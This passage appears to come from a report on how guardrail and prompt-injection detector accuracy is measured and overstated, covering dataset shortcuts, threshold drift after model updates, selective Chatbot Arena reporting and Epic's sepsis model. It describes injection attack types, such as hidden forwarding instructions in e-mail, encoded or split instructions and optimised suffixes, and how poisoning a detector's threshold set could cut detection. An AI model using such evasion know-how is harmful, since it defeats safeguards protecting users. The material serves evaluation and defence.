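Suppose a vendor trains a guardrail on 1,000 harmless office e-mails and 1,000 harmful chat messages. The rule "e-mail means harmless" classifies all of them correctly. It also scores 100 percent in cross-validation, because every part of the shuffled data contains only harmless e-mails and harmful chats. If the guardrail has learned this rule, it will let through a customer's e-mail that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. It will also flag every harmless chat message.

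Fomin's collection makes this kind of shortcut easy. After merging two closely related datasets, Fomin had 17, of which six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. For those 11, any feature that identifies the dataset also reveals the label.

The enron result fits this explanation. The probe wrongly flagged about 1 percent of that dataset's ordinary office e-mails when the dataset was included in training, and 17 percent when it was left out. The e-mails that remained in training came largely from two datasets of attacks, so the probe may have learned to treat e-mail as a sign of an attack, though Fomin didn't test this directly.

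Fomin tested whether the datasets are easy to tell apart. A second classifier, trained to name the dataset that a prompt came from, was right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. The harm classifier could therefore have used differences between the datasets as a shortcut, but this result doesn't show that it did.

To look for signs of use, Fomin broke the model's internal activity into thousands of features, each meant to correspond to a recognisable pattern such as role-play or garbled text. The harm classifier gives each feature a weight. Fomin trained it once on everything and once without each dataset, then calculated how much of the weight survived in the worst case:

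**Retention of feature j** = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets i, of (weight of j without Dᵢ ÷ weight of j with everything)

A retention near 1 means the feature matters whichever datasets are present. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28 percent were shortcuts on Llama and 44 percent on Gemma. Other reasonable cut-offs gave shares from 14 to 56 percent on Llama.

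These shortcuts don't fully explain the gap. When Fomin removed all 14 from the Llama classifier, its AUC hardly changed because other features made up for the loss, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Datasets with only harmful or only harmless prompts can't be the whole cause either, since the average gap was still 12.5 points on five datasets that mix the two.

### Attempts to close the gap

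Fomin tried seven standard remedies. Some gave small datasets or rare types of attack more influence in training, one penalised the classifier for learning anything that identified the dataset, and another deleted the shortcut features. The remedies changed overall accuracy on left-out datasets by amounts ranging from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

The worst remedy removed the 16 directions in the model's internal activity that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one set of e-mail attacks but fell by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing random directions instead had almost no effect. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify harm, so a vendor can't simply remove it.

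All seven remedies reused the same data. Adding examples of the missing kind may work much better. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) found this with a different type of classifier, one that reads the text itself. Akhi generated 5,441 artificial prompts. The classifier scored 100 percent with a random split, but 75.5 percent when Akhi kept three types of attack out of training (encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages). Flagging everything in that second test would have scored 66 percent. Adding 24 examples of encoded text or split instructions to the training data raised accuracy on part of the test from 66.7 to 96.5 percent.

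That repair was probably easier than a real one, because a program wrote the prompts from a limited set of templates. In the random split, 70 percent of test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Still, the result gives vendors a practical reason to run the test, because they can use it to decide which data to collect next. It also means a published failure could be out of date within weeks, so vendors should be free to publish the repaired result beside it, provided they retest on data they didn't use for the repair.

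### How the choice of datasets changes the result

A left-out dataset may still resemble the ones used for training. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of plainly harmful requests, and when Fomin left them out together instead of one at a time, accuracy on them fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent. About a tenth of the prompts in the collection, all harmless, also had an exact copy in another dataset, which made some left-out tests easier than they should have been. A vendor could shrink its reported gap by splitting one source into several similar datasets.

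A vendor that chooses only one outside dataset has even more freedom. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran 15 released prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in e-mails, tables and code. The other two, AgentDojo and τ-bench, reproduce what an AI agent receives when it looks up a calendar or a customer's order. Liu set each detector's threshold to give a 1 percent false-positive rate on each benchmark.

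| Detector | Attacks caught, BIPIA | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

The detectors' ranking on BIPIA was almost unrelated to their ranking on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Training data explain part of this. PIGuard had been trained on 1,116 BIPIA inputs, so its 95.1 percent was not an external result. Horizon-Labs shared no data with any of the benchmarks in the sources that Liu searched, yet its external results ranged from 38 to 100 percent. If a disclosure rule required only "an external result", its maker could truthfully publish whichever of these it liked. To prevent this, the rule would have to require vendors to name the datasets before testing or report every one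 they tried.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a vendor's paper, reports both kinds of test but leads with the internal one. Goehausen and Sousa tested their detector on 16 public benchmarks. The headline figure comes from ordinary cross-validation, in which each of the five parts had an F1 between 98.5 and 98.7 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 84.4 percent. The leave-one-dataset-out results appear later, as one of several checks. These results include more than most vendors publish, with a chart of the score for every left-out benchmark and a statement that one built around role-playing falls substantially below the average.

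### Public prompts and customers' messages

Even a carefully chosen collection of public datasets can differ from what customers' users type. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested how this difference affects harmless prompts, using detectors that, like Fomin's, read the inside of a language model. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5 percent of the prompts in Dolly, a curated set of harmless instructions, then ran the detectors on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had typed. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 percent of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on which language model it read. They had set the thresholds on only 200 prompts, but they calculate that chance would rarely raise the rate above about 9 percent.

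Dolly is also one of Fomin's harmless datasets. When it was left out of training, Fomin's probe correctly classified 99.6 percent of it as harmless. This external result may be good simply because tidy written instructions are easy to recognise as harmless.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false alarms back to about 5 percent, but on Llama 2 it also cut the average share of attacks that MTK caught from 96.5 to 57.0 percent. MTK missed almost all attacks of some types. One type, which adds a string of optimised characters to a harmful request, had an AUC of 0.918 on Llama 3, yet MTK caught only 0.2 percent of those attacks. Most of them scored higher than most harmless prompts but just below the threshold. A buyer therefore can't tell from Fomin's AUC of 0.912 on left-out data how many attacks the guardrail would stop.

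ToxicChat isn't a perfect substitute for a customer's traffic either, since its users were trying out a chatbot demo.

### Thresholds after a model update

A guardrail that passes an external test can fail later even if what users type doesn't change. A guardrail probe depends on the numbers inside another company's language model, and those numbers change when the company releases a new version. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures the effect in 18 before-and-after comparisons. Each probe kept a threshold that flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts before the update. After the update, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

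In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. For the platform in the earlier example, with 93,000 harmless messages a day, this would mean about 14,000 false alarms instead of 940. The AUC only fell from 0.917 to 0.911, so a vendor that monitored the AUC alone would have missed the increase. In the comparison that went the other way, the share of harmful prompts caught fell from 73.8 to 36.5 percent, and again the AUC barely changed.

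The worst case involved replacing a raw language model with a version trained to follow instructions, which is a bigger change than most customers would make. Routine updates also hurt performance. Of four updates from one release of a chat model to the next, one more than doubled the false-positive rate, and another cut it by about 95 percent but also greatly reduced detection.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines the same problem, mainly using AUC. Storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory left most probes reliable, but training the model further often made them unreliable. By the paper's AUC-based criteria, none of the 18 probes above would have counted as out of date.

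The fix that takes the least work is to keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and set the threshold again. With 1,000 stored prompts, this brought the false-positive rate back to almost exactly 1 percent in all nine comparisons where the researchers reported it. A new threshold can't restore detection that the update has weakened, and the stored prompts give attackers a new target. Someone who slipped ten well-chosen harmful prompts into the set could reduce detection to less than 2 percent.

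These results apply to probes. A separate guardrail such as Llama Guard doesn't use the chatbot's internal numbers, so replacing the chatbot's model won't change the guardrail's scores on users' prompts. A published test result for a probe is of little use unless it includes the version of the underlying language model, and the vendor would have to repeat the test after each update to that model.

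### Predicting errors without reading the messages

A vendor may object that it can't measure its guardrail's accuracy on customers' messages because its privacy terms forbid staff to read them. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, tries to solve this problem with a second model that takes a message and the guardrail's verdict and predicts whether the verdict is right. This model learns from labelled public data, so no person has to read the customers' messages.

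Faulkner and colleagues tested the idea with three open guardrails (a small Granite Guardian, Qwen3Guard-8B and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard), leaving out each of 13 datasets in turn. Averaged over the datasets, the guardrails' own verdicts were right 58, 68 and 69 percent of the time, and they missed roughly half the harmful items. Many of the datasets contain prompt injections, which general content guardrails may not be designed to catch.

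The best version of the second model, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, correctly judged 84, 79 and 83 percent of those verdicts. Simply trusting the guardrail would have been right 58, 68 and 69 percent of the time. The gains were uneven, and for Qwen3Guard, the version with the best average did better than trusting the guardrail on only six of the 13 datasets.

Some versions also gave a probability that each verdict was right. On unseen datasets, even the best of these probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, so a vendor couldn't use them to estimate its overall accuracy. They were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be right. By accepting only the highest-ranked verdicts, an operator could keep the error rate to 10 percent while settling between 24 and 36 percent of cases, depending on the guardrail, and send the rest to a stronger automated check.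 Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for this kind of sorting, not as a replacement for measuring performance directly. To publish an accuracy figure for customers' traffic, a vendor would still need some customers to let it label a sample.

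## Private testing and selective scores on Chatbot Arena

A vendor that runs several tests can advertise the best score. Outsiders can rarely catch a guardrail vendor doing this, because the other scores stay inside the company. The best-documented case in machine learning involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots.

### How the leaderboard works

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It has since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena counts only votes cast before the visitor sees the models' names.

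Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength, π, and estimates all the strengths together from the votes:

**Chance that model i beats model j** = πᵢ ÷ (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The site then converts the strengths to a points scale like the one used in chess. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent of votes against its rival, and one with an 11-point lead about 51.6 percent. The method assumes that each model's votes are a fair sample of how well it performs.

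### Meta's 27 private variants

The site also tests models before their release. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, published a policy that let developers enter unreleased models under anonymous labels. The site collected votes, sent the score privately to the developer and removed the model. A developer could therefore enter many versions, release the one with the highest score and never mention the others.

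Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these private entries. They collected votes from January to March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and ten to Google. A separate leaderboard for models that read images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic labs. The counts are approximate, since a model can name the wrong developer.

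The model Meta listed on Chatbot Arena also differed from the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that its entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference". They then added the downloadable version to the site.

Many of the people who wrote *The Leaderboard Illusion* work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They say they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was getting few votes.

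### The arithmetic of picking the best

Choosing the highest of many scores produces a figure that is too high, even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a vendor has 27 versions of a guardrail, each with a true accuracy of 85 percent, and tests each one on its own random set of 400 items. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is:

√(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 400) = 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points

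The highest of 27 such scores will, on average, be about 2.0 standard errors above the true value. The vendor can therefore expect its highest-scoring version to score about 88.6 percent, 3.6 points too high. On a fresh test, the same version would average 85 percent. A buyer who saw both results might blame distribution shift for the drop, when it came entirely from the vendor's choice to report the highest score.

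The lowest of the 27 scores would be about 81.4 percent for the same reason. A critic who published only that score would mislead buyers just as much, so a rule requiring vendors to publish only their worst result would bias reported scores downward.

In practice, a vendor would probably test all 27 versions on the same 400 items. If those items happen to be easy, every version scores higher, which doesn't help any one version beat the rest. Only the luck that differs between versions matters. If any two versions' scores have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

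**Expected excess of the best score** = standard error × expected maximum of n standard normal draws × √(1 − ρ)

This follows from the statistical model in Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* They measured the correlation in 12 families of related language models on another public leaderboard, and the median was about 0.7. If guardrail versions are about as similar, sharing a test set cuts the excess by nearly half:

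| Equally good versions tested | Excess of best score, separate tests | Excess of best score, shared test (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |
| 27 | 3.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points | 2.2 points |

The correlation has to be calculated on the headline score. In one family of Qwen models, Yang and Chen found a correlation of 0.90 across all the individual questions, but only 0.46 on a score that averaged two benchmarks equally. The smaller benchmark had under a tenth of the questions but accounted for 91 percent of the random variation in the average. A guardrail vendor that averages F1 over several datasets could have the same problem with its smallest dataset. At a correlation of 0.46, the best of 27 versions would score about 2.6 points too high. However, the 0.46 estimate is sensitive to assumptions.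 It rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects in the larger benchmark, rather than single questions, as the random sample.

These calculations also assume that the vendor chose its 27 versions before seeing any scores. If it studies the errors and trains the next version to fix them, it can fit the test set much more closely. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives an example from a competition with public and private test sets. One model scored 0.856 on the public set and 0.832 on the private one. The model with the best private score, 0.860, scored only 0.844 on the public set, so anyone choosing by public score would have rejected it.

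### How much private testing helped

Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage of private testing on Chatbot Arena, but their paper gives two different estimates. In a summary, they report that testing ten variants adds about 100 points, but in the main text they report that testing 20 adds about 50.

In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators disputed the larger figure. They said the original simulation had drawn scores from a bell curve whose arbitrary spread determined the answer. Their own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that they simulated identical submissions using real votes from the site.

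The operators' estimate is about right for the effect of luck alone. On the site's scale, 3,000 votes between evenly matched models give a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest score among 50 identical models should be about 14 points too high. With only 1,000 votes per model, the highest score among 27 would be about 22 points too high.

The variants in Singh and colleagues' simulation differed in quality, so the gain from picking the best one came partly from getting a better model and partly from luck. Chatbot Arena's operators see no harm in developers picking their best variant, since a good benchmark should help people find the best model. That is a reasonable defence of private testing, but it doesn't justify treating the winning score as an unbiased measure of the winner.

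"Better" here also means better at pleasing the site's voters. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mix that was 70 percent Arena data, its win rate against a Llama model on 500 prompts from the site was 49.9 percent, compared with 23.5 percent when they used none. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. The operators replied that the experiment used an AI judge instead of human voters, so it doesn't show what would happen on the live site.

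Singh and colleagues ran one test on the live site. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The operators correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped and the gap was ordinary noise, but a developer that keeps only the higher score benefits from this noise. With margins of about 21 points either way, keeping the higher of two identical copies' scores adds about 6 points on average.

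The operators' strongest point is that the error shrinks as new people vote. If luck raised a model's score by 11 points over its first 3,000 votes, only about one of those points would remain by the time it had 27,000. A guardrail's published score gets no such correction unless someone runs the guardrail on new data.

The two sides also disagreed about access. The operators said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine, more than OpenAI or xAI. They promised to state in a future policy that developers could test several variants, which suggests the old policy hadn't made this clear.

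### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. The site has done neither. In May 2025, LMArena began marking a released model's score as provisional until the model received 2,000 fresh votes, if its developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a broader rule from September 2025, which labels any model "preliminary" if the site first tested it anonymously.

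Arena's policy, last updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants and get the results privately. If a model is already public, the developer can't stop testing once it starts, and Arena will publish the score. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. That rule addresses the mismatch in the Llama 4 case, but readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

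Other leaderboards show that fuller disclosure is possible. *TabArena* (2025) describes a benchmark for models that work with tables of data and sets out a submission process that makes every attempt to join the leaderboard public.

Small gains still matter on Arena because the top models' scores are so close. In early September, the top ten were within about 15 points of each other, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The first-placed model had more than 27,000 votes, so any early luck would have little effect on its score by then, but a new model in eighth place still had a preliminary score.

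The company also has more money at stake. Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena calls itself a neutral third party, but it sells evaluations to the same kinds of companies it ranks. Also in October, it launched an Alignment Index, which ranks AI agents on failures such as taking unauthorised actions or falsely claiming to have finished a task, so developers can now advertise an Arena ranking for safety too.

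### Choices a guardrail vendor can make

A guardrail vendor doesn't need a leaderboard to select its scores. After seeing the results, it can choose:

- **Which model version to report.** This is the Llama 4 case, and the table above gives the size of the advantage from luck.
- **Which threshold to use.** The vendor can pick the one that gives the highest accuracy on the test items themselves, although customers' messages may need a different one.
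- **Which test set to show.** The same detector can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, as Liu found.
- **Which metric to put first.** A high F1 can hide a high false-positive rate, as IBM's result on BeaverTails may have done.
- **How to run rivals' products.** Some guardrails are so sensitive to the prompt template that a vendor could make a competitor look much weaker by using a bad one.

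With three versions, three thresholds, four test sets and two metrics, a vendor has 72 possible headline figures before it decides how to run anyone else's guardrail. Even with only two modes to choose from, Alibaba added 3.7 points to Qwen3Guard's average F1 by choosing the better one for each dataset. That is about the gain expected by chance from picking the best of 27 equal versions in the example above.

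Each choice often has a good technical reason, but a vendor misleads buyers when it chooses after seeing the scores and doesn't mention the alternatives.

### How common selective reporting is

Good figures on selective reporting in machine learning are scarce. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that 67 percent of more than 2,000 psychologists surveyed admitted to it. The paper points out that someone could easily run the same survey in machine learning, but it doesn't cite one.

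The available evidence is less direct. *MetaLead* (2026) presents a dataset of published results and says that all earlier datasets of this kind recorded only each paper's best result. It also cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim, who found that 79 percent of papers on machine learning for fluid equations compared their method only with weak competitors. The share may be quite different for guardrails.

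Yang and Chen checked 394 cases in which one developer's model ranked just above another's. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to rule out chance, even before allowing for any hidden versions. A little selection would therefore often have been enough to change the order, though these results don't show that anyone selected scores.

### What checklists ask for

REFORMS, a checklist that Kapoor and colleagues published in 2024 for scientists who use machine learning, covers several of the choices above. It asks authors to describe all the models they trained, explain how they selected the final one and justify the models they compared it with. The checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks how authors chose their settings and whether they report error bars. It also asks whether the project used more computing than the published experiments, for instance on failed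 runs, but it doesn't ask for the results of those runs.

Neither checklist binds a company that publishes only a model card. Even for researchers, *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* criticized the requirements in such checklists in 2021 as "never binding". It described rewards as more promising. After one journal began putting badges on papers with good research practices, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 percent. Public data let others repeat an analysis, but they don't reveal which results researchers left out.

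Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask developers to report how many candidates they tested and provide a record showing that they fixed the list before seeing any scores. This resembles the registration of medical trials, in which researchers state their main outcome in advance. Developers could also retest the winner on new data. The vendor with 27 equal versions could pick a winner using 400 items, test only that version on another 400, and advertise the second score, which would average 85 percent.

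## The Epic sepsis model and external validation in medicine

Medical researchers sometimes test a finished product on new data and publish the score next to the vendor's, a check that guardrail vendors can skip. The best-known case involves a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a US company whose software stores the records of more than 325 million patients. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better the sooner treatment starts.

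### The Michigan test

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Every 15 minutes, the model scores each patient from 0 to 100 using a formula that adds up weighted items from the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic developed the formula using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems.

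Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. Outsiders couldn't easily see the document behind that figure, which *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) cites to an Epic website that requires institutional access. No regulator checked the figure either. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care*, the alert didn't need review by the Food and Drug Administration, and nobody ran a formal system to monitor its performance across hospitals.

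In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had a licence for the alert, published a test of it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7 percent. The alert's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of six, it went off in 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It caught 843 cases of sepsis and missed 1,709, a true-positive rate of 33 percent. Its false-positive rate was 17 percent.

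Of every 100 patients admitted, about 18 set off an alert, and two of them had sepsis. Another four had sepsis without an alert. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Healthcare Innovation gives higher numbers from the same study. Staff would have to examine 15 patients if the alert goes off only once for each, and 109 if they respond to every alert and look for sepsis within the next four hours. Nurses and doctors who find nothing that often may stop paying attention to the alerts.

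Some news reports misread the figures. Tech Brew (2021) mistook the AUC for accuracy and wrote that the model was "only correct 63% of the time". At a threshold of six, the model was about 80 percent accurate, whereas an alert that never went off would have been 93 percent accurate.

The researchers also examined how often the alert could have given staff new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis it flagged, 660 got timely antibiotics anyway (before sepsis began or within three hours afterward), and 183 did not. Those 183 were 7 percent of all the patients with sepsis. MedCity News (2021) incorrectly reported that the alert found only 7 percent of the patients whom clinicians had missed. About 40 percent of the patients with sepsis who had no alert also failed to get timely antibiotics, so the alert flagged roughly a fifth of all those treated late.

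### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold. A low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while doctors and nurses on a ward would want a higher one to reduce false alarms. Epic also said hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

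The choice of threshold can't explain the gap in AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the alert would still have missed at least the same 1,709 patients. A threshold of six was also within the range of five to eight that Epic recommended, and Michigan's hospital had chosen it for its own alerts, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

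Epic made a better argument when it said the model would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers cited the same 183 patients as evidence that the alert added little. The model raised alerts during about 38 hospital stays for every such patient it identified. Whether those alerts are worthwhile depends on how long each check takes and how much a few hours' delay harms a patient, neither of which AUC measures.

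An alert that ranks patients poorly could still help hospitals if it makes staff look for sepsis more often. Cull and colleagues found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44 percent after one hospital system introduced alerts based on Epic's model. However, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) warns that this before-and-after comparison relied on billing codes. If greater awareness led staff to record milder cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no more patients survived.

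### Who had sepsis, and when it began

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range came from disagreement about how to label sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic had counted patients as septic if their hospital billed for sepsis. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same patient might count in one place and not in another. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or a blood test. Epic had therefore built a model to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when.

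The Michigan researchers defined sepsis by signs of infection and organ failure in the patient's record, much as two federal agencies do. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides differed over what sepsis is and when it starts. But he thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use.

The timing matters because the original model used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon, the score passes six at 12:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 1:00. The alert comes 45 minutes before the official start of sepsis, so a tester could fairly count it as a success. But the doctor learns nothing from it, because the antibiotic order triggered it.

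Kamran and colleagues measured this effect on 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off and moved the cut-off earlier:

| Scores counted | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment or testing for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

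All three rows use the same hospital, model and definition of sepsis. A vendor could truthfully report 0.87 and a critic 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing. The last row is closest to what a doctor wants from an early warning, but it is also a harder test because the model has less information at that point. In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, staff had begun testing or treatment before the patient met the criteria.

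The definition of sepsis can change the result even when the timing rules are sensible. Dutta and colleagues ran Epic's revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians. They evaluated the same predictions against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality, 0.89 under an international consensus definition called Sepsis-3, and 0.85 under one designed for public-health surveillance. Between 2,366 and 5,832 patients counted as septic, depending on the definition.

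Each definition has a purpose, so none of these three scores is the true one. But a vendor that can pick the definition after seeing the results can raise its reported AUC by about nine points without improving the model.

### Variation between hospitals

A later study tested the original model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to pick out when many other patients are also very ill.

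Patel and colleagues obtained the figures for each hospital. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so all nine hospitals fell below Epic's range. The two hospitals with the highest sepsis rate, 12 percent of patients, had the lowest AUCs (0.54 and 0.56), and the two with the lowest rates had the highest AUCs (both 0.72). The correlation between sepsis rate and AUC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without the two 12 percent hospitals, so the sepsis rate alone would not have helped most of these hospitals predict how well the alert would work for them.

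Other researchers have got much better results from the same original model:

| Test of the original model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Epic, three health systems, sepsis identified from billing codes | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan study, admitted patients, clinical criteria | 0.63 |
| Nine-hospital study, admitted patients | 0.54–0.72 |
| Cull and colleagues, sepsis identified from billing codes | 0.83 |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems, emergency and admitted patients, Sepsis-3 | 0.65–0.84 |

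Cull and colleagues got a result at the top of Epic's reported range when they identified sepsis much as Epic had. This supports Singh's view that Epic reported its own test honestly, but it doesn't make Epic's figures a good guide for a hospital that wants to find sepsis its doctors have not yet noticed.

Patel and colleagues combined external validations of the original model into an average AUC of 0.65, but that average covers only three studies and leaves out Cull and colleagues' result. Two of the three studies come from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so some patients were probably counted twice. The range across hospitals is more useful to a buyer than the average.

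### The revised model

Epic said it began work on a new version of its sepsis model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Becker's Hospital Review). The new version uses the Sepsis-3 definition, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. Andrew Wong had also led the critical 2021 study, so he had no obvious reason to favor Epic. The AUC was 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Ohio. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. The new version outperformed the old one on the same patients at every site.

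Much of the apparent rise from 0.63 to 0.82 or more still comes from testing on different people. The 2021 study covered admitted patients, whereas the new one also included people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are plainly not septic, so they are easy to rank below patients who are. The difference was large in Dutta and colleagues' study, where the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

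False alarms are also common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Following Epic's guidance, Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic within their first hour without a blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. Excluding them is reasonable when judging early prediction, since no alert could have given much warning. But if they are counted as missed, the alert would catch about 42 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan rather than 60 percent.

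Dutta and colleagues checked whether the new version still depends on doctors' actions. Ignoring scores after orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3. Ignoring scores after the first order for lactate, a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis, cut the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless report no significant loss in their discussion section. The new version seems to depend much less on treatment than the old one, but some of its accuracy may still come from doctors' suspicion of sepsis.

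### How often medical models do worse outside

Yu, Mohajer and Eng, at Johns Hopkins, reviewed 86 radiology algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that 70 of the 86 did worse on the outside data, 21 of them substantially. Chance alone would have made roughly half score lower even if the outside data had been no harder, so the share with a substantial drop, about a quarter, is the more informative figure.

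External tests can also be too easy. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* quotes Yu and colleagues, who describe an external set of breast ultrasound images that "contained very straightforward examples".

Reported drops are smaller in some fields. *Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* found a combined AUC of 0.93 in 15 studies with internal tests and 0.90 in eight with external ones. The share of cancers detected fell from 89 to 83 percent, while specificity was about the same. The two groups contain different studies, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one algorithm's performance fell.

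Patel and colleagues' review, which covers studies up to August 2025, allows a comparison between several products from one vendor:

| Epic tool | Epic's AUC | Combined outside AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, original version | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death within a year or so | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

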